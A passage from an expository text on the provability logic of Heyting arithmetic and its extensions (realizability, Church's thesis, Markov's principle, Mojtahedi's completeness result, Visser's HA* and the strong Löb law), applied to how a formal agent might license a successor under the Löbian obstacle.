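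HA also cannot prove the general claim that the search will succeed, □(A ∨ □A) → □A. When A is 0 = 1, A ∨ □A is equivalent to □(0 = 1), so the claim becomes □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1). By Löb's theorem, if HA proved this, it would prove □(0 = 1), and the existence property would then give an actual proof of 0 = 1. So HA does not prove the claim if it is consistent. Myhill and Friedman showed that HA cannot prove its own disjunction property either, as Mojtahedi (2019) recalls in *Hard Provability Logics*.

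M's designers can know that the search will end, since they can use Nelson's argument in full, but M has to start searching without a general proof that it will finish. The demand no longer applies to M's eventual actions, but confidence in the search before it starts still depends on something that HA cannot prove.

### Church's thesis as an axiom

HA cannot prove everything that is realizable, so one might add axioms that bring it closer to realizability. The best-known candidate is CT<sub>0</sub>, a form of Church's thesis. It states that if for every x there is a y with A(x, y), then some program computes such a y from each x. CT<sub>0</sub> is realizable because a realizer of "for every x there is a y" computes a suitable y from x. By Nelson's theorem, HA + CT<sub>0</sub> is consistent.

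PA refutes CT<sub>0</sub>. Moschovakis and Vafeiadou show this by taking A(x, y) to mean that one of these holds:

- y = 0, and program x never halts on input x.
- y = w + 1, where w codes the complete run of program x on input x.

PA proves by excluded middle that every x has such a y. Suppose a program e computed such a y from each x. When e runs on its own number, it halts, so the run has a code w, and e must return w + 1. But under the usual coding, the output of a run is never larger than the run's code, so e cannot return more than w. Therefore no such program exists, and this instance of CT<sub>0</sub> is false in PA.

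An agent that adopts CT<sub>0</sub> therefore proves some sentences that a classical agent refutes, such as the negation of ∀x (Halts(x) ∨ ¬Halts(x)). If M adopted CT<sub>0</sub>, it could no longer freely combine its results with those of a classical helper.

The extended version, ECT<sub>0</sub>, also covers conditional claims, where a suitable y exists only for those x that satisfy some condition. The condition must be "almost negative", which means that it contains no "or" and that "exists" occurs only directly in front of an equation. In 1971 Anne Troelstra showed that this axiom captures Kleene's realizability. Khaniki (2020), in *Not all Kripke models of HA are locally PA*, states the result in two parts:

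- HA + ECT<sub>0</sub> proves that every sentence A is equivalent to "some number realizes A".
- HA + ECT<sub>0</sub> proves A exactly when HA proves "some number realizes A".

By the second part, HA + ECT<sub>0</sub> proves an instance of the reflection schema □<sub>HA</sub>A → A only if HA proves that the instance has a realizer. When A is 0 = 1, HA would again have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. So HA + ECT<sub>0</sub> does not prove reflection even for the weaker theory HA, although every instance of the schema is realizable.

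ECT<sub>0</sub> also gives M no new permits of the kinds discussed in connection with the negative translation. Suppose HA + ECT<sub>0</sub> proves ∀x ∃y F(x, y) = 0. Khaniki shows in a few steps that PA proves it too:

1. By Troelstra's result, HA proves that some number realizes the sentence.
2. By the existence property, HA proves this of a particular number n.
3. By Kleene's clauses, HA proves that program n halts on every x and returns a pair whose first member y satisfies F(x, y) = 0.
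4. So HA proves ∀x ∃y F(x, y) = 0, and PA does too.

If M's permits are claims that M′ never outputs a forbidden action, or that M′ always halts with an acceptable output, ECT<sub>0</sub> adds nothing.

### Markov's principle as an axiom

Markov's principle would let M pass from "this search cannot fail" to "this search succeeds" under an assumption as well as in theorems.

The realizer for Markov's principle is a plain search that tests 0, 1, 2 and so on until a number passes. *Computational Interpretations of Markov's principle* (2016) explains that the premise ensures the search ends, but this step itself requires classical logic or Markov's principle, because the premise is only that the search cannot run forever. Moschovakis and Vafeiadou accordingly write that the principle implies its own realizability. A constructivist who doubts the principle will also doubt that the search realizes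 it.

Georg Kreisel devised a version of realizability in which every program has a type and always halts, and used it to show that HA does not prove Markov's principle. His version excludes open-ended searches because nothing in their construction limits how long they run.

PA proves Markov's principle, so unlike Church's thesis the principle does not conflict with classical logic. It therefore gives M no new permits of the two kinds above, because HA already proves all such claims that PA proves. Moschovakis and Vafeiadou regard both axioms as doubtful from an intuitionistic point of view. Church's thesis restricts mathematics to what programs can compute, which Brouwer's intuitionism does not. HA with both axioms added is also less well understood than HA alone. According to *Strictly Positive Fragments of the Provability Logic of Heyting Arithmetic* (de Almeida Borges and Joosten, 2023),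 nobody knows exactly which laws of propositional logic hold in it.

### Löb's theorem with the new axioms

Let T be HA plus ECT<sub>0</sub>, Markov's principle, or both. A program can check whether a sentence is an axiom of T, so Löb's theorem holds for T and its provability predicate □<sub>T</sub>, as it does for every such extension of HA. Litak and Visser state the general result for arithmetical theories that extend a constructive theory much weaker than HA, and they stress that Löb's argument is fully constructive.

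Saul Kripke's proof of Löb's theorem from the second incompleteness theorem is not intuitionistically valid. It takes a theory that does not prove A and adds ¬A as an axiom. Classically, the resulting theory is consistent. Intuitionistically, the original theory might prove ¬¬A without proving A, in which case adding ¬A produces a contradiction. Someone who knew only this proof could easily, but wrongly, suspect that Löb's theorem depends on classical logic.

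The new axioms preserve what M gained from HA. Litak and Visser note that HA with either or both axioms is closed under a form of realizability that, like Kleene's strengthened version, tracks more than the program. These theories also have the disjunction and existence properties. So if T proves A ∨ □<sub>T</sub>A, it proves A, and M can search for the proof.

### When a realizable claim is true

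Realizability is useful for showing that axioms are safe to combine. Every instance of the reflection schema for HA is realizable, and so is ECT<sub>0</sub>. By Nelson's theorem, M's designers can add all of them to HA without contradiction and still extract a realizer from every proof. The argument relies on Extract being correct, so the designers have to reason in a theory stronger than HA. Löb's theorem also applies to the enlarged theory's new provability predicate.

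But a consistent theory in which a program realizes every theorem can still prove sentences that are classically false. For example, the negation of ∀x (Halts(x) ∨ ¬Halts(x)) is realizable, although classically every program either halts on its own number or does not. A classical designer would not want M to act on such a sentence.

Whether a statement is realizable also depends on which programs are allowed as realizers. *Modified realizability subtoposes and total Weihrauch reducibility* (2026) studies realizers that may consult an oracle, a source of answers outside the program. It finds that CT<sub>0</sub> is not realizable for most of the computable oracles it considers. Realizers also differ in the kind of information they provide. One of the methods that Berger and Oliva compare was developed for arithmetic with infinitely large numbers. In that method, a realizer of A ∨ B contains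 a candidate for each side without indicating which is correct, so M could not use it to decide between A and □A.

These differences matter less for many claims about a successor. Some claims combine computable tests using only "and", "or", "for all" and "exists", with no "if" or "not" outside the tests. An example is "For every temperature there is a valve setting that keeps the pressure within bounds." Kleene's clauses imply, by induction on the structure of the sentence, that any sentence of this form is true if it has a realizer. If M reasons in a theory with realizable axioms, its designers can therefore trust every theorem of this form that M proves, now or later. M cannot use the same argument to approve a successor that reasons in M's own theory, because it would again have to prove □<sub>T</sub>A → A for sentences A that it has not proved.

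## What Heyting arithmetic can prove about its own provability

HA does not prove □A → A as a general law, or even the weaker □A → ¬¬A. Testing laws one at a time cannot rule out that some untested law would give a constructive agent what it needs. Provability logic addresses this by seeking a complete list of the general laws about □ that a theory can prove. Robert Solovay found the list for PA in 1976. The same problem for HA stayed open for more than forty years, and HA turned out to prove laws about its own provability that have no counterpart for PA.

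### Provability logic and Solovay's theorem

The formulas of provability logic contain letters p, q and so on, the symbol ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the usual connectives, and □. To interpret a formula in PA, we replace each letter with a sentence of arithmetic and read □ as provability in PA. The formula belongs to the provability logic of PA if PA proves the resulting sentence whichever sentences we choose for the letters. For example, □(p ∧ q) → □p belongs to it, but □p → p does not.

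Solovay proved that this logic is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. GL has two rules, modus ponens and necessitation, and these axioms:

- every tautology of classical propositional logic
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □A → □□A
- □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem in formalized form

PA proves every interpretation of these axioms. The hard part of Solovay's theorem is showing that no law is missing, and his proof uses Kripke models. A model for GL is a finite set of nodes connected by arrows. If a path of arrows leads from one node to another, there is also a direct arrow between them in that direction, and no path returns to its starting point. The model specifies which letters are true at each node. □A is true at a node if A is true at every node its arrows reach.

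If GL does not prove a formula, some finite model makes it false at some node. Solovay encoded this model in arithmetic by defining a program F that starts at the root and goes through all PA proofs in order. F moves along an arrow to a node d when it finds a proof that it will not end up at d. If F ended up at such a d, PA would have proved something false, so F never leaves the root, though PA cannot prove this. Replacing each letter p in the formula with "F ends up at a node where p is true" gives a sentence that PA does not prove.

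Saitou and Noguchi verified the theorem in Lean. GL is decidable, so a program can determine whether any proposed law holds. The theorem does not depend much on the choice of classical theory. GL is also the provability logic of the set theory ZF, so a classical agent would gain no new propositional laws about □ by moving from arithmetic to set theory.

### The intuitionistic version and its models

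The logic iGL is GL with the theorems of intuitionistic propositional logic in place of the classical tautologies. HA proves every interpretation of every theorem of iGL, because it satisfies the derivability conditions and can formalize the proof of Löb's theorem. Dick de Jongh showed in 1970 that if HA proves every interpretation of a formula without □, then that formula is a theorem of intuitionistic logic.

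Models of iGL need two relations between nodes. Sierra Miranda (2023), in *On the Provability Logic of Constructive Arithmetic*, writes them as ≼ and ⊏. The relation w ≼ u means that u is a possible later state of knowledge than w, or w itself, and whatever holds at w still holds at u. The relation w ⊏ v does the work of the arrows in a GL model. "And" and "or" depend only on the node itself, and the other clauses are:

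- A → B holds at w if, at every u with w ≼ u, B holds whenever A does.
- ¬A holds at w if A holds at no u with w ≼ u.
- □A holds at w if A holds at every v with w ⊏ v.

If w ≼ u and u ⊏ v, then w ⊏ v must hold. Otherwise □A could hold at w and fail at the later state u. For iGL, ⊏ must also be transitive and have no infinite chains.

One model has three nodes a, b and c, where a ≼ b and a ⊏ c. The only other links are from each node to itself under ≼, and the letter p holds at no node.

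| Node | Does □p hold? | Does ¬□p hold? |
|---|---|---|
| a | No, because p fails at c | No, because □p holds at the later state b |
| b | Yes, because b has no ⊏ link to any node | No |
| c | Yes, because c has no ⊏ link to any node | No |

So □p ∨ ¬□p fails at a, and iGL does not prove it. The formula ¬¬□p holds at a, because every node from a onwards can still develop into one where □p holds. Therefore ¬¬□p → □p also fails at a. Nodes such as b and c make every boxed formula true, even □⊥, so they represent situations where the theory is inconsistent.

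### Laws that iGL misses

GL is complete for PA, so one might expect iGL to be complete for HA. It isn't. Daniel Leivant showed in 1975 that HA proves

□(B ∨ C) → □(□B ∨ C).

Suppose a helper reports a proof of "route B is safe or route C is safe". By Leivant's law, a constructive M can conclude that there is a proof of "route B is provably safe, or route C is safe". Applying the law to the other side gives □(□B ∨ □C). Ardeshir and Mojtahedi derive the law using the strengthened form of realizability that tracks provability. HA cannot prove in general that a decision can be extracted from a proof of a disjunction, but for any one proof of B ∨ C it can prove that the selected side is provable.

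PA does not have Leivant's law for its own provability. Let B be "PA is consistent" and C be "PA is inconsistent". PA proves B ∨ C by excluded middle. With Leivant's law, PA would then prove that it proves "PA proves its own consistency, or PA is inconsistent". By the second incompleteness theorem, which PA can verify, both alternatives imply that PA is inconsistent. PA would therefore prove "PA proves its own inconsistency", which is false if PA is sound. Since GL is complete for PA, neither GL nor the weaker iGL contains Leivant's law.

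PA proves everything HA does, including Leivant's law for □<sub>HA</sub>. But the law fails when □ refers to provability in PA, because excluded middle lets PA prove disjunctions without settling which side holds.

Albert Visser found further laws in the early 1980s. One of them is

□¬¬□A → □□A.

The law □¬¬□p → □□p is the formal counterpart of Markov's rule. If a helper derives a contradiction from the assumption that the ship's safety has no proof, M can conclude that there is a direct proof that a safety proof exists. For PA the law is trivial, because double negations cancel. To show that iGL does not prove it, we can add a node r to the model above, with r ⊏ a and r ⊏ c. Since ¬¬□p holds at both a and c, □¬¬□p holds at r. But □p fails at a, so □□p fails at r.

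Another of Visser's laws shows the cost of cancelling double negations under an assumption:

□(¬¬□A → □A) → □(□A ∨ ¬□A).

If HA can prove ¬¬□A → □A for a particular A, it can also decide whether A is provable. HA therefore usually cannot prove Markov's principle for statements about proofs, so designers who want an agent to use it would have to add it as an axiom.

The remaining known laws come from admissible rules. A rule that leads from A to B is admissible if HA proves B whenever it proves A. As de Almeida Borges and Joosten explain, Visser showed that HA and intuitionistic propositional logic have the same admissible rules, and each of them gives a law □A → □B. Rosalie Iemhoff later showed how to obtain all these rules from one family, known as Visser's rules. A simple case gives

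□(¬A → (B ∨ C)) → □((¬A → B) ∨ (¬A → C)).

Suppose M knows of a proof that if a tank does not leak, then the main pump or the spare pump will fill it. M can conclude that there is also a proof of a stronger statement, that either the main pump will fill the tank if it does not leak, or the spare pump will fill it if it does not leak. Here the pump is chosen before anyone inspects the tank. The choice cannot depend on how one establishes that the tank does not leak, because a proof of a negation contains no information that a program could use to choose.

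All these laws lead from one boxed statement to another. If M's licensing rule accepts □A as a permit, the laws can turn one permit into another, but none of them leads from □A to A.

### HA cannot prove its own disjunction property

Leivant's law lets M infer □(□B ∨ □C) from □(B ∨ C). M would often prefer □B ∨ □C, without the outer box. The law □(B ∨ C) → (□B ∨ □C) expresses the disjunction property. HA has this property, but John Myhill in 1973 and Harvey Friedman in 1975 showed that HA does not prove that it does.

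A short argument using Löb's theorem shows why. Apply the diagonal lemma to two sentences at once to get B and C such that HA proves:

- B ↔ "some number codes a proof of C, and no smaller number codes a proof of B"
- C ↔ "some number codes a proof of B, and no smaller number codes a proof of C"

B and C cannot both be true. If they were, the smallest proof of B and the smallest proof of C would have the same code number, but a proof has only one last line. HA can verify this. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

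1. HA proves (□B ∨ □C) → (B ∨ C). Given a proof of either sentence, HA can check all smaller numbers and find the smallest proof of B or C. If it is a proof of C, then B is true. If it is a proof of B, then C is true.
2. Suppose HA also proves □(B ∨ C) → (□B ∨ □C).
3. Then HA proves □(B ∨ C) → (B ∨ C), from lines 1 and 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, HA proves B ∨ C.
5. By the disjunction property, HA proves B or HA proves C, so by the reasoning in line 1, one of the two sentences is true.
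6. Suppose B is true. Then C has a proof, because this is part of what B claims. B also has a proof, because a finite computation confirms it. HA therefore proves two sentences that it can show to be incompatible, so it is inconsistent. The case where C is true is the same.

So if HA is consistent, it does not prove the law in line 2. The Löbian obstacle comes back in line 3, because if HA proved its own disjunction property, it would also prove an instance of the reflection schema for a sentence it cannot prove.

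This limits how M can use the property that helped it meet the demand of disjunctive trust. Suppose M designs a successor M′ that starts moving once it has proved B ∨ C, turning left if it finds a proof of B and right if it finds a proof of C. M cannot show in general that M′ will ever choose a direction, even though a successor that reasons in HA always will.

### The search for a complete list

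Visser's early work also gave a procedure for deciding which "letterless" formulas HA proves. These formulas contain only ⊥, □ and the connectives, and they express claims such as "HA is consistent" or "if HA proves its own inconsistency, then it is inconsistent".

In 2001, Iemhoff approached the full problem with a richer language that includes a connective ▷, called preservativity. A ▷ B means that for every Σ<sub>1</sub> sentence S, if HA proves S → A, then HA proves S → B. A Σ<sub>1</sub> sentence has the form ∃n F(n) = 0, where F is computable. Examples are "program e halts" and □A. □B is the special case of A ▷ B where A is trivially true. *Intuitionistic and Constructive Modal Logics for Classical Modal Logicians* (Sato, 2026) gives an example of a law that holds for HA but not for PA: if A ▷ C and B ▷ C, then (A ∨ B) ▷ C.

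Iemhoff found a uniform set of axioms that covered all the laws known at the time, and conjectured that it was complete. If it is, it also gives all the laws about □. According to Sato, the exact preservativity logic of HA is still open.

Ardeshir and Mojtahedi simplified the problem by allowing only Σ<sub>1</sub> sentences in place of the letters. A finite search can confirm any true Σ<sub>1</sub> sentence, and HA can prove this, so the law p → □p holds for every letter p. Their 2018 paper in the *Annals of Pure and Applied Logic* gives a complete and decidable list of laws for this case.

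The main difficulty was formulas with one implication nested to the left of another, such as ¬¬p → p, which abbreviates ((p → ⊥) → ⊥) → p. Ardeshir and Mojtahedi used an algorithm of Visser's to replace such formulas inside boxes with simpler ones. For example, they could replace ¬¬p → p with p ∨ ¬p because HA proves □(¬¬B → B) ↔ □(B ∨ ¬B) for every Σ<sub>1</sub> sentence B. Once the nesting is gone, HA's laws are exactly the theorems of iGL with A → □A added.

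To show that the list was complete, they adapted Solovay's program to models with two relations. Their example for the disjunction property has a node α with α ⊏ β and α ⊏ γ, where p holds only at β and q only at γ. At α, □(p ∨ q) holds, but □p and □q both fail. Solovay's original program would not carry this over to HA, because it does not guarantee that HA proves the disjunction at α. They therefore changed the rule for moving to a node to also account for what HA has to prove there.

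In *On Provability Logic of HA*, Mojtahedi (2022) removed the restriction to Σ<sub>1</sub> sentences. His axioms are those of iGL together with □A → □B for certain pairs of formulas A and B. A pair qualifies if, for every formula E in a certain class of test formulas, iGL proves E → B whenever it proves E → A. Roughly, a test formula must imply its own provability, and a suitable substitution must reduce it to a formula without implications nested to the left. Mojtahedi also showed that the whole logic is decidable.

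Mojtahedi's completeness proof builds on the earlier theorem for Σ<sub>1</sub> sentences. Suppose the axioms do not prove a formula A. He replaces the letters in A with other formulas, chosen so that the logic for Σ<sub>1</sub> sentences does not prove the new formula either. The earlier theorem then provides Σ<sub>1</sub> sentences for which HA does not prove the new formula. Combining the two substitutions gives arithmetical sentences for which HA does not prove A.

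Mojtahedi posted the theorem as a preprint in June 2022, and Saitou and Noguchi reported in September 2026 that it was still under review. De Almeida Borges and Joosten treated the problem as solved in 2023, as did Sierra Miranda. Visser and Litak (2024), in *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb*, wrote more cautiously that Mojtahedi claims a characterization, and Sato describes the result as announced. Saitou and Noguchi plan to check the arguments in Lean, which would be especially useful for a proof this intricate.

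### Laws that are true but not provable

A formula can also be a law in a weaker sense, if all its interpretations are true, whether or not the theory proves them. Solovay found a complete axiomatization of these laws for PA too. Its axioms are the theorems of GL and all formulas □A → A, and its only rule is modus ponens. Necessitation is excluded because it would lead from □⊥ → ⊥ to □(□⊥ → ⊥). Löb's axiom would then give □⊥, which is false.

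Testing whether a formula is on this list requires only finitely many cases of reflection. Saitou and Noguchi verified that it is enough to assume □B → B for each subformula □B and check whether the formula follows in GL.

For HA, Mojtahedi had already shown in 2019 that when the letters stand for Σ<sub>1</sub> sentences, the true laws are likewise those that follow from the provable ones together with □A → A. The disjunction property needs no separate axiom, because Leivant's law leads from □(B ∨ C) to □(□B ∨ □C), and reflection then gives □B ∨ □C.

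M's designers can use these additional laws if they accept that HA is sound. They can conclude, for example, that M′ will eventually turn left or right. M cannot reach this conclusion in HA, although it can follow every step of the argument except the last.

### After adding Markov's principle and Church's thesis

Much less is known about HA with Markov's principle and the extended form of Church's thesis, a theory sometimes called Markov's arithmetic. Its propositional laws are an open problem, which *Lewis meets Brouwer* connects with the question of which propositional formulas are realizable. The propositional laws of many other extensions are known. If one adds purely propositional principles to HA, and finite models characterize the logic they generate, the new theory has exactly the propositional laws of that logic.

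There is one partial result for Markov's arithmetic. In some constructive theories, the laws that hold depend on whether letters stand for complete sentences or for formulas with free variables. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Visser proved in 2006 that in Markov's arithmetic the same laws hold either way.

HA's special laws about □ also may not hold in theories that extend it. PA, for example, extends HA but does not satisfy Leivant's law. In the classical case, GL is the provability logic of a wide range of theories. Sierra Miranda studied theories weaker than HA as a step towards finding out whether constructive theories are similarly uniform, which remains an open question. But Löb's theorem holds for Markov's arithmetic, so its provability logic, though still unknown, cannot include □A → A.

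### No hidden law of self-trust

If Mojtahedi's theorem is correct, every law written with propositional letters, connectives and □ either follows from his axioms or fails for some sentences of arithmetic, and a program can determine which. There is then no unnoticed law of this kind that lets HA trust itself.

One can show without the program that adding axioms of the form □A → □B to iGL never yields the reflection schema □A → A or the statement that HA is consistent. If every boxed formula is read as true, whatever is inside the box, all the axioms of iGL remain valid. So does every axiom of the form □A → □B, because both sides are true. The rules preserve validity. But □⊥ → ⊥, which expresses the consistency of HA and is an instance of reflection, now means "if true, then false", which is invalid. Löb's theorem had already ruled out □A → A, independently of the preprint.

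Delegation suggests a subtler candidate. Let p be "M′ takes the action" and q be "the action achieves the goal". From the design of M′, M can prove p → □q. If M's licensing rule accepts □(p → q), M could approve M′ using the law

□(p → □q) → □(p → q).

This law never removes the last box, so the reading above does not exclude it. But the law fails when p is □⊥ and q is ⊥. The left side becomes □(□⊥ → □⊥), which is trivially provable. The right side becomes □(□⊥ → ⊥), the claim that HA proves its own consistency. If HA proved this claim, then by the existence property HA would also prove its own consistency, and so would be inconsistent. So a wider licensing rule does not let M use a general law of this form to approve its successor.

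Reflectively coherent trust involves "for all", so propositional laws do not cover it. The corresponding law is ∀x □A(x) → □∀x A(x). In Weaver's counterexample, this law would let HA prove that its own consistency is provable, which leads to the same contradiction.

A full list of HA's quantified laws may be impossible. Valery Vardanyan showed that no program can list all the quantified laws of PA, so no usable set of axioms can generate them. De Almeida Borges and Joosten note that the quantified laws of HA have hardly been studied. They did find a complete and decidable list of the laws that are implications between formulas built from "and", "for all" and ◇, where ◇A means that A is consistent with the theory. HA and PA have exactly the same laws of this kind, so a constructive agent that reasons only about such consistency claims has no advantage over a classical one.

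The results also concern only the standard provability predicate, "some number codes a proof of A". Other ways of talking about proofs can have different laws. *The Basic Intuitionistic Logic of Proofs* gives a complete logic for statements of the form "x is a proof of A" in HA, a result obtained while the problem for □ was still open. Visser and Litak describe an example, due to Visser and Jetze Zoethout, in which □ has a different arithmetical interpretation and the complete logic is iGL with the law A → □A for all sentences. HA's ordinary provability satisfies this law only for some sentences.

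## Theories that prove "if A, then A is provable"

HA proves A → □A when A is a Σ<sub>1</sub> sentence. The completeness principle extends this law, the converse of reflection, to every sentence A. HA does not prove the principle in general, so M's designers would have to add it. The principle sounds constructive because, on the proof reading, anyone who can assert A already has a proof of A, but this again treats a justification for A as a derivation in one particular theory.

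### Why a classical theory cannot use it

Suppose a theory T extends HA and proves A → □A for every sentence A, where □ means provability in T itself. T can then reason about its own consistency:

1. Suppose ¬□⊥, so T is consistent.
2. By the completeness principle, □¬□⊥.
3. Since ¬□⊥ abbreviates □⊥ → ⊥, line 2 is □(□⊥ → ⊥). Löb's theorem in its formalized form gives □⊥.
4. This contradicts line 1, so ¬¬□⊥.

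These steps do not use excluded middle. If T is classical, it can cancel the double negation and prove □⊥, "a contradiction is provable". T may still be consistent, just as PA remains consistent if one adds the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. But everything follows from a contradiction, so T also proves □A for every A. Visser and Litak compare the box in such a theory to an operator that makes every sentence true. In an August 2026 survey, Sato calls the classical logic "degenerate".

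A classical agent with the wider licensing rule, which accepts □A as a permit, would then have a permit for every action. An intuitionistic agent has only ¬¬□⊥, which is not a permit for any action. This is one of the clearest differences that dropping excluded middle makes, provided that some intuitionistic theory with the principle proves ¬¬□⊥ but not □⊥.

### Visser's theory HA*

Albert Visser described such a theory in 1982. HA* is HA plus every sentence A → □<sub>HA*</sub>A. (The earlier comparison of HA and PA used the same name for a different theory, HA with the reflection schema added.) The definition looks circular, because the axioms mention provability from those same axioms. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* avoids the circle by translating each sentence A into a sentence A°:

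| Sentence | Translation |
|---|---|
| an equation | the same equation |
| A ∧ B | A° ∧ B° |
| A ∨ B | A° ∨ B° |
| ∃x A | ∃x A° |
| A → B | (A° → B°) ∧ □<sub>HA</sub>(A° → B°) |
| ∀x A | ∀x A° ∧ □<sub>HA</sub>∀x A° |

HA* consists of the sentences whose translations HA proves. The translation's clauses for "if" and "for all" add a claim of provability, so every translated sentence implies its own provability, meaning that HA proves A° → □<sub>HA</sub>A° for every A. The proof is by induction on the structure of A. If an equation is true, a computation proves it. If A° ∨ B° holds because A° does, then A° is provable, and so is the disjunction. A translated "if" already includes the claim that it is provable, and that claim is itself provable by internal necessitation.

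HA can also verify that HA* proves A exactly when HA proves A°. The translation of A → □<sub>HA*</sub>A therefore reduces to A° → □<sub>HA</sub>A°, which HA proves. So HA* proves the completeness principle for its own provability.

HA* is consistent if HA is, because ⊥ is its own translation. More generally, the two theories prove the same Σ<sub>1</sub> sentences. Since □<sub>HA*</sub>⊥ is a Σ<sub>1</sub> sentence, if HA* proved it, HA would also prove it, and HA would then prove the false claim that HA* has a proof of ⊥. So if HA is sound, HA* does not prove □<sub>HA*</sub>⊥, although it does prove ¬¬□<sub>HA*</sub>⊥.

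Applying the same construction to PA gives a theory PA*, in which excluded middle does not hold in general. For PA* to prove A ∨ ¬A, PA would have to prove that A° is either true or provably false, and it cannot prove this for every A. PA* is easier to analyse than HA*. Mojtahedi recalls that Visser found the complete provability logic of PA*, which is iGL with the completeness principle and one further law, □(A → B) → (A ∨ (A → B)).

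### A consistent theory that refutes its own consistency

HA* proves ¬¬□⊥, so it refutes its own consistency statement, ¬□⊥. The table compares three theories, with □ standing for provability in the theory concerned. Its entries hold if HA is sound and the classical theory is consistent.

| Sentence | HA | HA* | Classical theory with the completeness principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | not provable | not provable | provable |
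| ¬¬□⊥ | not provable | provable | provable |
| ¬□⊥ | not provable | not provable | not provable |

The translation shows how HA* can refute its consistency statement without being inconsistent. "Not" is a special case of "if", so translating it also adds a claim of provability. The translation of ¬□⊥ is equivalent to "HA is consistent, and HA proves that HA is consistent". By the second incompleteness theorem, which HA can prove, these two claims cannot both be true. HA* therefore refutes a statement stronger than consistency, which does not require a contradiction in HA.

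With the usual meaning of "not", though, ¬¬□⊥ is false, because HA* is consistent. M's designers therefore cannot accept every theorem of HA* as true in the usual sense. Visser and Litak call HA* "perhaps, not philosophically a convincing theory" and value it as a tool. Visser used it, for example, to simplify Michael Beeson's proof that HA does not prove two principles about the continuity of computable operations. In his dissertation, *Aspects of Diagonalization & Provability*, Visser says he considers classical mathematics "just plainly true", so he probably did not intend HA* to correct it.

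HA* refutes Gödel's sentence G, which satisfies G ↔ ¬□G, even though G is true. If G holds, the completeness principle gives □G, which contradicts ¬□G.

HA* fails reflectively coherent trust more severely than HA does. Let N(g) again be "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1", now for proofs in HA*. HA* proves every instance N(0), N(1) and so on, and it proves that every instance is provable. But it refutes ∀g N(g), which is its consistency statement, whereas HA only fails to prove the corresponding statement about its own proofs.

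Double negations are also less informative in HA* than in HA. HA is closed under Markov's rule, so when it proves that a search cannot fail, it also proves that the search succeeds. HA* proves ¬¬□⊥, which means that a search for a contradiction in HA* cannot fail, but it does not prove □⊥, which means that the search succeeds. Adding Markov's principle to HA* would make □⊥ provable. M could also derive □⊥ if it accepted all the theorems of a classical helper, because one of them is □⊥ ∨ ¬□⊥ and HA* refutes ¬□⊥.

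### The strong Löb law

The completeness principle also strengthens Löb's theorem. Suppose □A → A. By the completeness principle, □(□A → A), and Löb's theorem then gives □A. With the original assumption, this gives A. A theory with the completeness principle therefore proves the strong Löb law:

(□A → A) → A

The strong Löb law in turn implies the completeness principle, by an argument that Visser and Litak adapt from Dick de Jongh. Suppose A, and let B be A ∧ □A. If □B, then □A, which together with A gives B. So □B → B, and the strong Löb law gives B, which includes □A. Programming language researchers use the strong law as a rule for recursive programs. Weaver adopts the completeness principle for assertibility, written As(A).

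The ordinary Löb's theorem applies only when a theory has proved □A → A, while the strong law also applies when □A → A is only assumed. Since A trivially implies □A → A, HA* proves that A and □A → A are equivalent. This strengthens the Löbian obstacle, because in HA, M could suppose that proofs of "the ship is safe" are reliable and work out what follows without assuming that the ship is safe, but in HA* that supposition is equivalent to assuming that it is safe.

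In HA*, the designers also can't use the usual method of moving the obstacle to a stronger theory, which is to add a consistency statement as an axiom. Adding the consistency of HA to HA, or even the whole reflection schema for HA, gives a consistent, stronger theory. But HA* refutes its own consistency statement, so adding that statement to HA* produces a contradiction. They can't add the consistency of HA to HA* either, because HA proves that HA is consistent if and only if HA* is. M can still approve a successor that uses only a fixed finite part of HA's axioms, as it could in HA, because HA* contains HA.

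Disjunctive trust does become easier in HA*, because A implies □A and so "A or □A" implies □A. If M has proved the disjunction and the wider licensing rule accepts □A, M can act immediately. In HA, M might first have to search for a proof of A. HA* doesn't make that proof shorter, and M still needs the wider rule to avoid the search.

### The logic iSL and its models

The strong Löb logic, iSL, is iGL plus the completeness principle, A → □A, for every formula A. *A new calculus for intuitionistic Strong Löb logic* (2023) describes it as the smallest intuitionistic modal logic with both this principle and Löb's axiom.

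Its models are the models of iGL in which w ⊏ v implies w ≼ v, so ⊏ leads only to possible later states of knowledge. If A holds at w, it also holds at every node that ⊏ reaches from w, so □A is true at w.

The smallest interesting example has two nodes, a and b, with a ≼ b and a ⊏ b. At b, □⊥ holds because b has no ⊏-successor. At a, □⊥ fails because ⊥ fails at b. But ¬□⊥ also fails at a, because a ≼ b and □⊥ holds at b. So ¬¬□⊥ holds at a while □⊥ does not.

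In a classical model, a node has no later states except itself. Since w ⊏ v implies w ≼ v, ⊏ could connect a node only to itself, which Löb's axiom rules out. With no ⊏ links, every boxed formula is true at every node, which is the degenerate case Sato describes.

The logic iSL is decidable. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* proves that its theorems are the formulas that hold in all finite models of this kind. Van der Giessen and Iemhoff (2020), in *Proof Theory for Intuitionistic Strong Löb Logic*, give a proof system in which every proof search ends, and use a variant of it to construct a countermodel for any formula that has no proof. *A new calculus for intuitionistic Strong Löb logic* adds computer-checked proofs about a system of this type.

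Visser and Litak show that iSL proves every formula without propositional letters equivalent to ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, or to a trivially true formula. For example, "if HA* proves its own inconsistency, then it is inconsistent" (□□⊥ → □⊥) is equivalent to "HA* is inconsistent" (□⊥). HA* proves exactly the same letterless formulas as iSL.

With letters, HA* has more laws than iSL. Mojtahedi found one that resembles the law about choosing a pump before anyone inspects the tank:

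□(□⊥ → (¬A → (B ∨ C))) → □(□⊥ → ((¬A → B) ∨ (¬A → C)))

In *The Σ₁-Provability Logic of HA\**, Ardeshir and Mojtahedi (2018) give a complete list of the laws that hold when the letters stand only for Σ<sub>1</sub> sentences, and show that it is decidable whether a formula is one of these laws. They reduce the problem to HA by showing that a formula is a law of HA\* in this sense exactly when its translation is a law of HA.

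Visser and Zoethout used "slow" provability to find a theory whose laws are exactly those of iSL. Slow provability allows an axiom with code number x only if a certain very fast-growing function has a value at x. The function has a value at every number, so the restriction excludes no axioms, but HA cannot prove that. Their theory proves the completeness principle for a theory based on slow provability, and iSL describes their theory's ordinary provability. So the general laws that a theory proves about itself can depend on how one describes its axioms.

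### Which theorems of HA* M can act on

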